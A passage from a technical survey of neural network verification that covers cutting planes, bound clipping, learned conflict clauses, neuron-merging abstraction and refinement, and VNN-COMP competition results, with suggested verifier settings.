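| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |

The partial version solved 301 of the 344 problems, DeepPoly 202 and the full version 94. Most of the partial version's gain over DeepPoly comes from the eight-layer network. On the softmax network, the full version solved every problem but took 6,485 seconds on average. The partial version averaged 54 seconds on the ones it solved. The full version is Shmuel and Katz's stand-in for earlier multi-neuron methods, so its poor results on the other networks don't show that those methods would do as badly.

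### Cutting planes and their multipliers

GCP-CROWN, from *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), adds joint constraints directly to back-substitution, so they can be used without an LP solver. These constraints are called cutting planes, or cuts, because they cut away part of the relaxation without removing any of the network's real behaviour. Each cut gets a non-negative multiplier, as a split constraint does in β-CROWN.

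In the DeepPoly example, back-substitution bounds the first output by 1.5a + 0.5b + 2, and then by 5.5. The cut says that p + 1 − a − b is never negative, so adding μ times this expression keeps the upper bound valid for any μ of at least 0:

(1.5 − μ)a + (0.5 − μ)b + μ(p + 1) + 2.

With the same upper lines for a and b, this becomes p + 0.5q + 4 − μ, as long as μ is at most 0.5. The upper bound is 5.5 − μ. Its derivative is −1, so the gradient steps raise μ to 0.5, where the bound equals the true maximum of 5.

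In their experiments with cuts, Zhou and colleagues tuned the slopes and multipliers together using Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent. On one group of benchmarks they took 20 steps, with an initial step size of 0.1 for the slopes and 0.02 for the multipliers.

GCP-CROWN took its cuts from CPLEX, a commercial solver for problems with whole-number variables. A newer method, BICCOS, derives its cuts from conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that cannot occur in a violation. For example, ReLU(p + q − 1) and ReLU(p − q − 1) can never both be positive, because their pre-activations add up to 2p − 2, which is never positive. Since neither ReLU exceeds 1, their sum cannot exceed 1 either, whereas their separate upper lines allow a sum of 1.5.

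The table gives the share of properties proved by β-CROWN without cuts and by the two methods with cuts. The average time for the proved cases is in brackets, and the last column is the largest share that could be true:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 71.0% (4.3 s) | 71.5% (6.6 s) | 76.0% (6.9 s) | 76.5% |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0% (4.0 s) | 47.5% (10.5 s) | 48.0% (9.0 s) | 53.0% |
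| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0% (8.3 s) | 49.5% (12.2 s) | 51.0% (10.8 s) | 65.0% |
| oval22 | 66.7% (29.4 s) | 83.3% (63.5 s) | 83.3% (31.7 s) | 96.7% |

On the digits, BICCOS resolved nearly all the cases that β-CROWN could not. The longer times overstate the slowdown because they include harder cases that only the methods with cuts could prove.

### Clipping with constraints the verifier already has

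A verifier computes many linear expressions but makes little use of each one after getting a number from it. Clip-and-Verify (Zhou et al., December 2025) reuses these expressions as constraints. One kind of constraint comes from neuron splits. If a subproblem assumes that a neuron is inactive, the neuron's lower symbolic bound can be at most 0. The other kind comes from the margin. The property is already proved wherever the margin's lower bound is positive, so only the remaining inputs need further work.

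The simpler of their two methods, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. To find the new limit for one input, it sets every other input to the end of its range that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for the input in question. Their example has p in [−1, 2] and q in [−2, 1], and two neurons:

- the first has the pre-activation p − 7q + 6, which lies in [−2, 22]
- the second has the pre-activation 5p − q − 7, which lies in [−13, 5]

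The output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and it must never be negative. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron, CROWN's lower bound is about −3.17. The verifier splits the first neuron and takes the inactive case, where p − 7q + 6 ≤ 0:

1. For p, the easiest value of q is 1. This gives p ≤ 7 − 6 = 1.
2. For q, the easiest value of p is −1. This gives q ≥ 5/7.
3. The new box is [−1, 1] by [5/7, 1]. Over this box, the second pre-activation is at most 5 − 5/7 − 7, or about −2.71.

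The second neuron must therefore be inactive as well. Both neurons output 0, and the subproblem is proved. (The published walk-through stops at a bound of −2 after this step, but only because it treats the first neuron as still unstable and keeps its slope at 1. A slope of 0 would have finished the proof.)

Complete clipping leaves the box alone and tightens a hidden neuron's interval directly. To bound the second pre-activation from above, it subtracts β times the constraint:

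5p − q − 7 − β(p − 7q + 6).

The maximum of this expression over the original box is a piecewise linear function of β, with kinks at β = 1/7 and β = 5, where the coefficient of one of p and q becomes zero. Its slope is −22 before the first kink, −1 between them and 2 after the second, so its minimum is at β = 5. This gives a bound of −3, which is exact and slightly tighter than the −2.71 from relaxed clipping. With one constraint, sorting the kinks finds the minimum without gradient steps. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time and may miss the best combination, but the bound remains valid.

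These formulas could also replace the LP solver in the DeepSRGR example. The constraint p + 3q ≤ −3 clips p to [−1, 0] and q to [−1, −2/3], and complete clipping gives [−1/3, 1] for p − q. These are the same intervals as before.

The order of clipping and splitting also matters. For property A, the bound on the margin already proves the property for every input with x + y ≤ 1, so only inputs with x + y ≥ 1 remain. Clipping the full square with this constraint removes nothing, because the smallest box around the remaining triangle is the square itself. But after a split at x = 1/2, clipping removes every y below 1/2 from the left half. Zhou and colleagues therefore split first, then clip both halves with the constraint from the full square.

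They added clipping to α,β-CROWN and measured three benchmarks that it solves by splitting the inputs. Each cell gives the number of subproblems in millions and the total time for the properties proved:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed, after splitting | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 (281 s) | 2.6 (150 s) | 1.5 (169 s) |
| lsnc (controllers) | 142.3 (115 s) | 66.4 (98 s) | 5.3 (84 s) |
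| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 (1,581 s) | 2.3 (1,166 s) | 2.1 (2,846 s) |

The headline 96% reduction in subproblems comes from the controllers, where the time fell by only 27%. Clipping made a larger difference on some very hard control problems with a three-day time limit. For a quadrotor model, α,β-CROWN timed out without clipping but finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping.

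Clipping also helps when the verifier splits neurons. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, it reduced β-CROWN's average number of subproblems from 1,536 to 153 and raised the share of properties proved from 59.5% to 63.0%. Adding clipping to BICCOS, which uses cuts, raised the number of properties proved on oval22 from 25 to 27 out of 30.

### Remembering failed combinations

Besides bounds and cuts on values, a verifier can store facts about neuron states. The section on splitting neurons included an extra neuron, here called g, with the pre-activation x − y − 0.5, which could never be active together with h2. Once a verifier has found this, it can store the lemma "h2 is inactive or g is inactive", which logicians call a conflict clause. Whenever it later assumes that h2 is active, it can mark g as inactive without a split, and it can discard any subproblem that assumes both are active.

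NeuralSAT, one of the competition entrants, uses conflict clauses within a single run. Its DPLL(T) design comes from general-purpose logic solvers. One part of the program chooses neuron states, another checks whether the arithmetic allows them, and each failure becomes a clause that limits later choices. A clause that listed every split leading to the failure would rule out nothing new in the same run, because any other subproblem in the search tree already differs from the failed one in at least one split. A useful clause therefore has to leave out some of those splits.

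The shortest lemmas concern a single neuron, like the ones that Davis and colleagues' lookahead derives from trial splits in Marabou.

A clause that lists every split can still be useful in a different run. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse clauses when Marabou checks a series of related properties on one network. They prove that a clause remains valid if the new input set lies inside the old one and the set of forbidden outputs does not grow. Marabou passes the reused clauses to a SAT solver, a program that reasons about true and false statements, and runs it after bounding each subproblem.

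One test searched for the largest pixel change that a digit network could tolerate. Each search tries a series of sizes, going up after a proof and down after a counterexample. Clauses learned by Marabou at one size also hold at every smaller size, but not necessarily at larger ones, so each run reuses only clauses from larger sizes. With this reuse, the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images settled out of 1,000 rose from 160 to 185.

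The speed-up was larger, at 1.92 times, on 491 properties of a controller for docking spacecraft. Here Marabou halved the input region whenever a run timed out, and both halves inherited the clauses from the unfinished run. On average, the inherited clauses pruned a subproblem or fixed a neuron's state only 1.7 times, but doing so near the top of the search tree can save a lot of work.

The third test was to find small sets of pixels that are enough to determine the label of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse, and for those the average set shrank from 849 features to 844. Many runs examine different sets of pixels, so their input sets don't contain one another and clauses from one run can't be reused in another.

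### When tightening costs more than it saves

Tightening saves time if it reduces the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the time for each one. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems, but each one took almost four times as long, so the total time rose by 80%.

Zhou and colleagues varied the number of neurons per layer that complete clipping tightens, choosing them by their BaBSR scores. On the CNN-A-Mix network for photographs, the results were:

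| Neurons tightened per layer | Properties proved | Average subproblems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 s |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 s |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 s |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 s |

Tightening the bounds of every neuron removed more than two thirds of the subproblems but nearly doubled the time. Tightening 20 took about as long as tightening none and proved two more properties. These figures show no time saving, although the accompanying text reports one of up to 19%. A similar number was best on two larger image benchmarks, where tightening 20 neurons per layer was faster than tightening 10, and tightening all of them took about 50% longer than tightening 20. Tightening 20 random neurons took about 20% longer than tightening the 20 with the best scores.

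On the controllers, by contrast, each additional sixth of the neurons reduced the total time, from 13.4 seconds with none to 7.7 seconds with all of them. No single setting suits every network, so a user with many similar problems would benefit from trying a few settings on a sample first.

The benefit of these methods depends as much on the difficulty of the property as on the network. Most ACAS Xu properties took about a second with or without clipping, and complete clipping made them slightly slower. On one hard property, complete clipping reduced the time from 19.2 seconds to 3.6, and in 7 seconds it proved another that had timed out without clipping. Shmuel and Katz's joint constraints also slowed down easy problems.

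Repeating the same kind of tightening soon stops helping. DeepSRGR normally stops after five rounds. Of 15 properties it had failed to prove, it proved two when the limit was raised to 20 rounds and no others when it was raised to 50. In the regions it never ruled out, no neuron's state changed after the ninth round.

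## Verifying a smaller network in place of the original

The refinements described so far tighten the bounds on a network's neurons. A verifier can instead build a smaller network and verify that one. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* does this by merging neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. A proof that the smaller network's output never exceeds some limit therefore also holds for the original.

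The method assumes a single output, but a few extra neurons can combine several outputs into one. For a classifier, each wrong class gets a neuron that computes ReLU(wrong class's score − right class's score), and a final neuron adds these up. The sum is 0 exactly when no wrong class scores higher than the right one.

### Merging two neurons

Two neurons can be merged safely only if they affect the output in the same direction. The method therefore works backwards from the output, labeling a neuron "inc" if increasing its value raises the output and "dec" if decreasing its value raises it.

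Some neurons raise the output through some connections and lower it through others, so the method replaces them with copies that have the same incoming weights. *Abstraction and Refinement* gives the example of a neuron with a weight of 2 to one inc neuron, −1 to another and 4 to a dec neuron. One copy keeps the weight of 2 and is inc, while the other keeps −1 and 4 and is dec. Together, the copies have the same effect as the original neuron. The 2019 method also separates positive outgoing weights from negative ones, so the network can become four times as large before any merging starts.

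To merge two inc neurons in the same layer, the method takes the larger of their two weights from each earlier neuron and adds their outgoing weights. For dec neurons, it takes the smaller incoming weight instead.

In the running network, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(y − x) both add to the first output, so both are inc. Their weights from x are 1 and −1, and their weights from y are 0 and 1. The merged neuron is therefore ReLU(x + y), with an outgoing weight of 1 + 1 = 2, and the smaller network computes

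2(x + y).

At x = 0.3 and y = 0.8 this is 2.2, while the real output is 0.8. Its highest value is 4, compared with 3/2 from linear relaxation and a true maximum of 1.

The merged neuron is never below h1 or h2, because a larger weight on a non-negative value cannot lower the result. ReLU outputs are always non-negative, but an input that can be negative must first be shifted so that its range starts at 0.

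Property B (second output positive) needs a lower limit, so we negate the output and require the result to stay below 0. Now h1 and h2 are dec, so the merged neuron takes the smaller weights, −1 from x and 0 from y. It computes ReLU(−x), which is always 0. The second output is then at least 0.1 − 0.25y, which can fall to −0.15, the same lower bound that interval arithmetic gives.

### Separating neurons after a spurious counterexample

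Since 4 is above the limit of 1, the smaller network violates property A at x = y = 1. The original network satisfies it there, so the counterexample is spurious and the method has to separate the merged neurons. Only two neurons were merged, so separating them restores the original network and the merge has not helped.

With more neurons, the counterexample helps to choose which one to separate. For each original neuron, the method runs both networks on the counterexample and computes

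(change in an incoming weight) × (change in the neuron's value),

ignoring signs. It separates the neuron with the highest product.

Suppose three inc neurons have the pre-activations p − 2q, 4p − q and 2p − 3q. Merging them gives 4p − q. At a spurious counterexample with p = 1 and q = 0, the original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. For p − 2q, merging raised the weight from p by 3 and the value by 3, so the product is 9. The product is 0 for 4p − q and 4 for 2p − 3q. The method separates p − 2q, which has the largest product, and leaves the other two merged.

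A single separation may not remove the counterexample, but it never makes the smaller network less accurate. Finitely many separations restore the original network, so the procedure is complete if the verifier it uses is complete.

The method also needs a rule for how far to merge at the start. One option is to merge as many neurons as possible, which leaves at most four per layer. The other is to merge the neurons with the most similar weights first, test a set of sample inputs after each merge, and stop as soon as one violates the property.

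### Results with Marabou

The 2019 tool, CEGAR-NN, used Marabou to verify each smaller network. In tests on ACAS Xu with a limit of 20 hours per problem, CEGAR-NN solved 58 of 90 problems from two properties, while Marabou alone solved 35. On the problems both solved, the median time was 1,045 seconds with CEGAR-NN and 63,671 seconds with Marabou alone.

CEGAR-NN settled these properties on networks that averaged 385 neurons, more than the original 310, because the copies had enlarged the network before merging. These networks were still easier to verify, presumably because many neurons remained merged.

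Marabou on its own solved 893 of 900 robustness problems, while CEGAR-NN solved 805. But on the problems that both solved, CEGAR-NN's median time was 0.026 seconds and Marabou's was 15 seconds. CEGAR-NN's final networks had only 104 neurons on average. Merging seems to work very well when a coarse network is enough for a proof, but badly when the proof takes many refinements.

### Freezing neurons as well as merging them

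*Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) presents NARv, which needs only the inc and dec labels, so copying at most doubles the network. NARv can also freeze a neuron by replacing it with a constant, which is the neuron's upper bound if it is inc and its lower bound if it is dec. It then adds the constant to the next layer's biases and deletes the neuron. Freezing h2 at 1 in the running network bounds the first output by x + 1, which is at most 2. This matches the bound from ReluVal's constants and is much better than the 4 from merging.

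At each step, NARv picks the neuron with the lowest estimated value and chooses the merge or freeze that seems to lose the least accuracy. Refinement reverses these steps, but the order matters because merges in neighbouring layers affect one another. NARv therefore records which steps depend on which, and reverses a step only if no remaining step depends on it.

The tests used a digit network with 512 hidden neurons and a photograph network with 600. NARv ran with two exact verifiers, Marabou and Planet, and each problem had a limit of ten hours. The table gives average seconds, with the number of problems solved in brackets, out of 25 for digits and 12 for photographs:

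| Network and largest change | Marabou | Marabou with NARv | Planet | Planet with NARv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.02 | 60 (25) | 100 (25) | 366 (25) | 119 (25) |
| Digits, 0.03 | 7,085 (22) | 972 (25) | 1,182 (25) | 260 (25) |
| Digits, 0.04 | 17,063 (15) | 2,458 (25) | 1,143 (25) | 454 (25) |
| Digits, 0.05 | 28,465 (7) | 8,057 (20) | 1,276 (25) | 586 (25) |
| Photographs, 0.001 | 8,824 (12) | 1,582 (12) | 34,642 (1) | 12,682 (8) |
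| Photographs, 0.002 | 28,516 (4) | 12,545 (8) | 36,000 (0) | 19,097 (7) |
| Photographs, 0.003 | 36,000 (0) | 15,242 (7) | 36,000 (0) | 15,250 (3) |
| Photographs, 0.004 | 36,000 (0) | 15,201 (7) | 36,000 (0) | 21,187 (3) |

The headline reductions of 86.3% for Marabou and 78.0% for Planet both come from the digits at 0.03. On the easiest digit problems, NARv made Marabou slower. The choice of verifier also mattered a great deal: on the two hardest sets of digit problems, Planet alone was faster than Marabou with NARv. (The last two entries for Planet with NARv look wrong. If nine of the twelve problems had run for the full ten hours, the average would be at least 27,000 seconds.)

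NARv was also much faster than CEGAR-NN on ACAS Xu. The published speedups of 11.6 and 26.6 times are for the smallest input changes, one for each of CEGAR-NN's two ways of choosing the initial merges. All versions solved at least 98% of those problems. For changes four times as large, NARv solved 886 of 900, while the two versions of CEGAR-NN solved 327 and 233. CEGAR-NN's final networks had 684 to 887 hidden neurons on average, compared with 210 to 271 for NARv and 300 in the original. This comparison did not include Marabou alone, which had beaten CEGAR-NN on robustness problems in 2019.

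### Reusing results from the smaller network

After each refinement, these tools verify the new network from scratch, although it differs from the previous one by only a few neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) presents a method that reuses some of the earlier results.

Suppose a tool merges two inc neurons, v1 and v2, into v. Marabou splits on whether v is active. It proves that no violation occurs when v is active, but finds a spurious counterexample when v is inactive. The tool then separates v1 and v2. An input that makes both active would also have made v active, and the smaller network's output would have been at least as high. Marabou has already ruled out a violation when v is active, so it can skip the case where v1 and v2 are both active. It stores this as the clause "v1 is inactive or v2 is inactive".

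The clause applies only if the other splits in the same and earlier layers match those from the earlier run. In later layers, the verifier must also have already split every inc neuron, assuming it active, and every dec neuron, assuming it inactive.

Elboher and colleagues compared this method with CEGAR-NN on 1,080 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of two hours each. The new method timed out on 102 problems, compared with 125 for CEGAR-NN. It was faster on 188 problems and slower on 119, if we count differences of up to five seconds as ties. It visited 21.5% fewer states of the search tree, but storing and checking the clauses took 82 of its 885 seconds on average. It also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas plain merging works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

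### Attacking the smaller network first

Early in the procedure, the smaller network is so coarse that counterexamples are easy to find. In *CLEVEREST*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore run projected gradient descent on the smaller network first and call a verifier only if the attack fails. If the attack finds a counterexample, the tool tests it on the original network. It reports the counterexample if it also holds there, and otherwise refines the smaller network.

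On property A, the merged output 2(x + y) increases with both inputs, so the attack quickly reaches a value above 1. The tool runs the original network on that input, finds that the counterexample is spurious, and can refine the merged network without calling the verifier. Proving a true property still takes at least one verifier call.

CLEVEREST's tool solved 62 of 90 ACAS Xu problems about the "clear of conflict" advisory, while CEGAR-NN solved 41 in the same time limit. On the problems that both solved, CLEVEREST's tool took 2,076 seconds on average, 42% less than CEGAR-NN's 3,584. When a proof fails, CLEVEREST's tool only runs a quick attack, so starting with a very coarse network wastes less time.

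### Tightening the property along with the network

Merging neurons can also make verification slower than it would be without abstraction. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, show this on a network with one input, t, between 20 and 21. Its two neurons compute 10t and t, and their outgoing weights are 3 and 4, so the output is 34t. The property to verify is that the output is at most 800, which is true because the maximum is 714. Merging the neurons gives 10t with an outgoing weight of 7, or 70t. At t = 20 this is 1,400, so the verifier returns a spurious counterexample and the tool has to restore the original network.

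They solve this by raising the limit as well. The merged output exceeds the real one by 36t, which is at least 720. If the real output were above 800, the merged output would have to be above 1,520, but its maximum is 1,470. The tool can therefore prove the property using the smaller network, without refinement. On a real network, this method needs a sound lower bound on the difference between the two outputs, and finding one is itself a bounding problem. Cohen and colleagues report that the method solved significantly more problems on ACAS Xu and digit networks, with far fewer refinement steps.

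### Learning the merge by gradient descent

All these tools choose their merges and separations one at a time. Mukhopadhyay, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning DNN Abstractions using Gradient Descent* that, because each refinement is based on only one spurious counterexample, several bad choices in a row can leave the tool searching among networks that are larger or less accurate than necessary. They propose using continuous parameters to describe how the smaller network is built, so that gradient descent can search the possible abstractions as a whole.

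The previous example can illustrate how a merge becomes continuous, although this particular parameter is not taken from their paper. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weight by a positive number s and dividing its outgoing weight by s leaves the network's output unchanged. If we do this to the neuron that computes t and then merge, the incoming weight is the larger of 10 and s, and the outgoing weight is 3 + 4/s. The highest output for t between 20 and 21 is then:

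| s | Highest merged output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,470 |
| 2 | 1,050 |
| 5 | 798 |
| 10 | 714 |
| 20 | 1,344 |

Every positive s gives a sound abstraction, just as every relaxation slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound. Gradient descent starts at s = 1 and raises it. Once s reaches 5, the single merged neuron is enough to prove the property, and at s = 10 it matches the original network exactly. Ordinary merging always uses s = 1, so it can be improved only by separating the neurons again.

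Mukhopadhyay and colleagues likewise say that their parameters can express more general abstractions than earlier methods, and that the search is never restricted to suboptimal ones. The second claim is strong, because gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum. The number of neurons is a whole number, so a method that learns how far to shrink the network needs a continuous substitute for its size. The paper is five pages long and its abstract gives no measurements, so it is a proposal rather than evidence that learned merges speed up verification.

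ARVerifier, a later tool introduced by Liu, Dong and colleagues in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, uses gradients for a smaller part of the task. It runs projected gradient descent on the original network and collects the inputs visited. These tend to lie near the boundary between satisfying and violating the property, so they reveal excessive merging earlier than random samples do. ARVerifier still chooses which neurons to merge pair by pair, comparing their intervals, their values on these inputs and the effect of a merge on the network.

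### Why leading verifiers refine bounds instead

ARVerifier gives the most direct evidence of how much merging speeds up a modern verifier. On ACAS Xu and digit networks, it reduced verification time by at most 11.61% with α,β-CROWN, 18.70% with VeriNet and 12.20% with Marabou. The 2022 reductions for Marabou were much larger, but they were measured on different problems. Optimising the relaxation slopes and processing subproblems in batches had already brought far larger speed-ups than ARVerifier did.

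The gain is probably small partly because merging discards more information than a linear relaxation does, as it did on property A. A verifier can also adjust a relaxation, whereas ordinary merging sets the weights by a fixed rule. A verifier that splits a neuron can keep the bounds it already has, but refining a merged network changes the weights, so the verifier has to recompute most of the bounds.

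Merging is also harder to apply to other kinds of network. NARv was built for fully connected ReLU networks. A convolutional network can be rewritten as a fully connected one, but this loses the repeated weights that make convolutions compact.

Merging is most promising for hard problems on fully connected networks, when the exact verifier's running time grows steeply with the number of neurons. *Abstraction and Refinement* suggests trying fast bounds first, so that easy problems don't need merging. Merging could also help when someone checks the same output limit over many input regions. CEGAR-NN's merging rule uses the network's weights but not the input ranges, so the same small network could be used for every region, with refinement only where the check fails.

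## Choosing a verifier and reading benchmark results

People who need a proof usually choose an existing verifier rather than write their own. Most of the public evidence for that choice comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2020. Its results show which tools are strong overall, but they predict less reliably how a tool will do on a particular new network.

### How the competition works

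Every tool reads networks in the ONNX format and properties in the VNN-LIB format. The organisers run the tools on rented Amazon machines, and each team picks one of three equally priced machine types. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two each have fewer cores and a graphics processor. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances.

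The points for each instance are:

- 10 for a correct proof or counterexample
- 0 for a timeout, an error or the answer "unknown"
- −150 for a wrong answer

A wrong answer loses as many points as fifteen right answers earn, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. Tools get no extra points for speed. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up each tool's scores across benchmarks. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the teams vote for.

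Kaulen and colleagues report these results for the 16 regular benchmarks of 2025. The averages in the fourth column are simple divisions:

| Tool | Score | Benchmarks entered | Average per benchmark entered | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 16 | 98 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 16 | 89 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 15 | 82 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 14 | 71 | 1,872 |
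| NNV | 796.4 | 15 | 53 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 11 | 67 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 9 | 66 | 1,439 |

In July 2026, thirteen tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 points, ahead of Vibecheck (2,278.6), PyRAT (1,813.6), NeuralSAT (1,725.5), NNV (1,149.5), CORA (1,055.5), Bright (1,000.5) and n2v (984.5). SuperSimple, ACT, nnenum and SobolBox scored between 450 and 670, and Agate scored 0. The highest possible total rose from 1,600 in 2025 to 2,400 because there were more benchmarks. α,β-CROWN earned about 98% of the available points in both years.

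Vibecheck was new, and according to Ladner and colleagues, its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines mostly known methods, including zonotopes, optimised relaxation slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. One of its two developers, Stanley Bak, had already written the verifier nnenum, so this does not show that a beginner could do the same.

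### Where the differences come from

Three benchmarks from 2026 show what separates the tools. ACAS Xu has small networks with five inputs. CIFAR100 has two image classifiers with millions of parameters. The third, called "challenging certified training", has six image classifiers that were trained for provable robustness but still include many hard cases. Each cell gives the numbers of properties proved, refuted and left open:

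| Tool | ACAS Xu (186) | CIFAR100 (200) | Certified training (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 / 47 / 0 | 127 / 33 / 40 | 27 / 11 / 22 |
| Vibecheck | 139 / 47 / 0 | 125 / 33 / 42 | 22 / 11 / 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 / 44 / 3 | 104 / 33 / 63 | 16 / 4 / 40 |
| PyRAT | 139 / 47 / 0 | 88 / 31 / 81 | 6 / 10 / 44 |
| SuperSimple | 54 / 38 / 94 | 0 / 33 / 167 | 0 / 11 / 49 |

SuperSimple, which never splits, found as many counterexamples as the winner on both image benchmarks but proved no instances. The winner's lead there therefore came entirely from proofs, which apparently require splitting. For CIFAR100, this is partly because the benchmark's creators had removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove.

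On ACAS Xu, splitting can matter more than tight bounds. Agate, which combines plain interval arithmetic with input splits, proved 85 properties, while SuperSimple, which computes much tighter bounds but does not split, proved 54. Only Agate had a graphics processor, but computing bounds once on such a small network takes very little time on either machine. The tools that proved all 139 properties use both splits and tighter bounds than interval arithmetic gives.

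Differences in how the tools compute bounds are a likely reason α,β-CROWN proved 39 more CIFAR100 properties than PyRAT, since both split neurons on large ReLU networks. PyRAT relies on zonotopes, whereas α,β-CROWN adjusts slopes and multipliers by gradient ascent and adds cutting planes. Vibecheck also optimises its slopes, and it came within two proofs of the winner. But these tools differ in many other ways, so the cause can't be isolated from the competition results.

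The certified-training benchmark is hard because its creator, Konstantin Kaulen, chose instances by how long α,β-CROWN took on them. He ran the verifier on 10,000 properties for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. From each network's properties he then drew two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000 and three that timed out. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, had therefore already timed out on 18 of the 60 instances, close to the 22 it left unsolved in the competition.

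### How a ranking can mislead

A user who downloads the winning tool may not get the results in the table, because many teams tune their tools for each benchmark. NNV's developers tailor its method to the benchmark, and PyRAT's developers choose among several modes. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and tells users to use the main version for anything else. Teams must fix their settings before the organisers release the final instances, but they already know what kinds of networks and properties to expect. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning, which makes its second place in 2025 better evidence of how it performs with its default settings.

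Some benchmarks no longer show which tools are better. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 instances of an aircraft maintenance benchmark, and each scored 100. On one set of image classifiers, SuperSimple scored 96.7 without any splitting. Instances that no tool can settle don't help compare tools either.

One benchmark, Relusplitter, makes easy instances harder by rewriting the network so that stable neurons become unstable while the outputs stay the same. The running network shows how this is possible. Its neuron h1 = ReLU(x) is always active, but we can replace it with

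ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.5,

which equals x and has two unstable neurons. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the 220 Relusplitter instances and PyRAT 77.

Rescaling gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. In 2026, a control systems benchmark had 12 instances and a sentence classification benchmark had 1,080, so a single control systems instance could count 90 times as much. This helps explain how NNV finished above nnenum in 2025 although it solved 495 fewer instances. Scores are also relative to the best tool's result on each benchmark, so α,β-CROWN got 100 for the certified-training benchmark even though it left more than a third of the instances unsolved.

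A rival's mistakes can also change a tool's score. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR100 properties. When the organisers accepted only counterexamples that violated the property exactly, none contradicted these proofs, and NNV scored 100 while PyRAT scored 45. With a tolerance of one millionth, counterexamples contradicted 19 of NNV's proofs and its score fell to 0. PyRAT's score rose to 67, although PyRAT's answers had not changed.

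A claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. This is a weak check on benchmarks whose creators have removed most of the false properties. On the 2025 vision transformer benchmark, nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200 properties, so a program that always answered "proved" would have beaten every real verifier.

Skipping benchmarks also lowers a tool's total. Bright came seventh in 2026 after entering only 11 of the 24 benchmarks, but it averaged 91 points on those, while third-placed PyRAT averaged about 76 on all 24. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. For someone with such a network, its average is more informative than its rank, although teams tend to enter the benchmarks that suit their tools.

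Competitors also help decide what every tool is tested on. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and six of the nine people who wrote the competition report have a tool in the competition. The organisers publish the instances, the scoring scripts and every tool's answers, so outsiders can check the results.

Those published answers are also the best way to find out whether two tools complement each other, because the totals don't show which instances each tool solved. On CIFAR100 in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and Vibecheck 125. Together they may have proved anywhere from 127 to 167, depending on how many instances both proved. A user with a hard problem and spare computing time should consider running two tools that use different methods.

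### Settings to start with

Before choosing a complex configuration, it is worth running a short attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. In 2026, SuperSimple settled 46% of all regular instances this way without a graphics processor. For the rest, the results so far suggest these starting points, which are rules of thumb:

| Problem | Bounds | Splits | Search for counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about ten inputs | Linear relaxation, with clipping | Input ranges | Short attack, then one test point per box |
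| Many inputs, ReLU | Optimised slopes and multipliers | Neurons | Attack with many restarts |
| Other activation functions | Optimised slopes | Neurons, or inputs if there are few | Attack with many restarts, if the gradient is useful |
| No graphics processor | Linear relaxation or zonotopes; an exact solver for small networks | Inputs or neurons, shared among processor cores | Short attack |
| Closed-loop controller | Joint bounds on controller and system | State ranges and neurons | Simulated runs, then an attack |

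When the network has few inputs, the verifier can process millions of small boxes, so each one should take as little computation as possible. Relaxed clipping is a good default because it reduced the number of boxes and the total time on ACAS Xu. Gradient steps on the slopes are worth adding only if the boxes remain undecided after many cuts.

If the network has many inputs, it is worth doing more work on each subproblem. Xu and colleagues used 100 gradient steps for the original problem and 10 for each subproblem, which is a reasonable start. FSB is a good first choice for picking which neurons to split, since it had the best average times in most of the recent tests. If many subproblems remain, cutting planes and clipping for about 20 neurons per layer are worth trying next.

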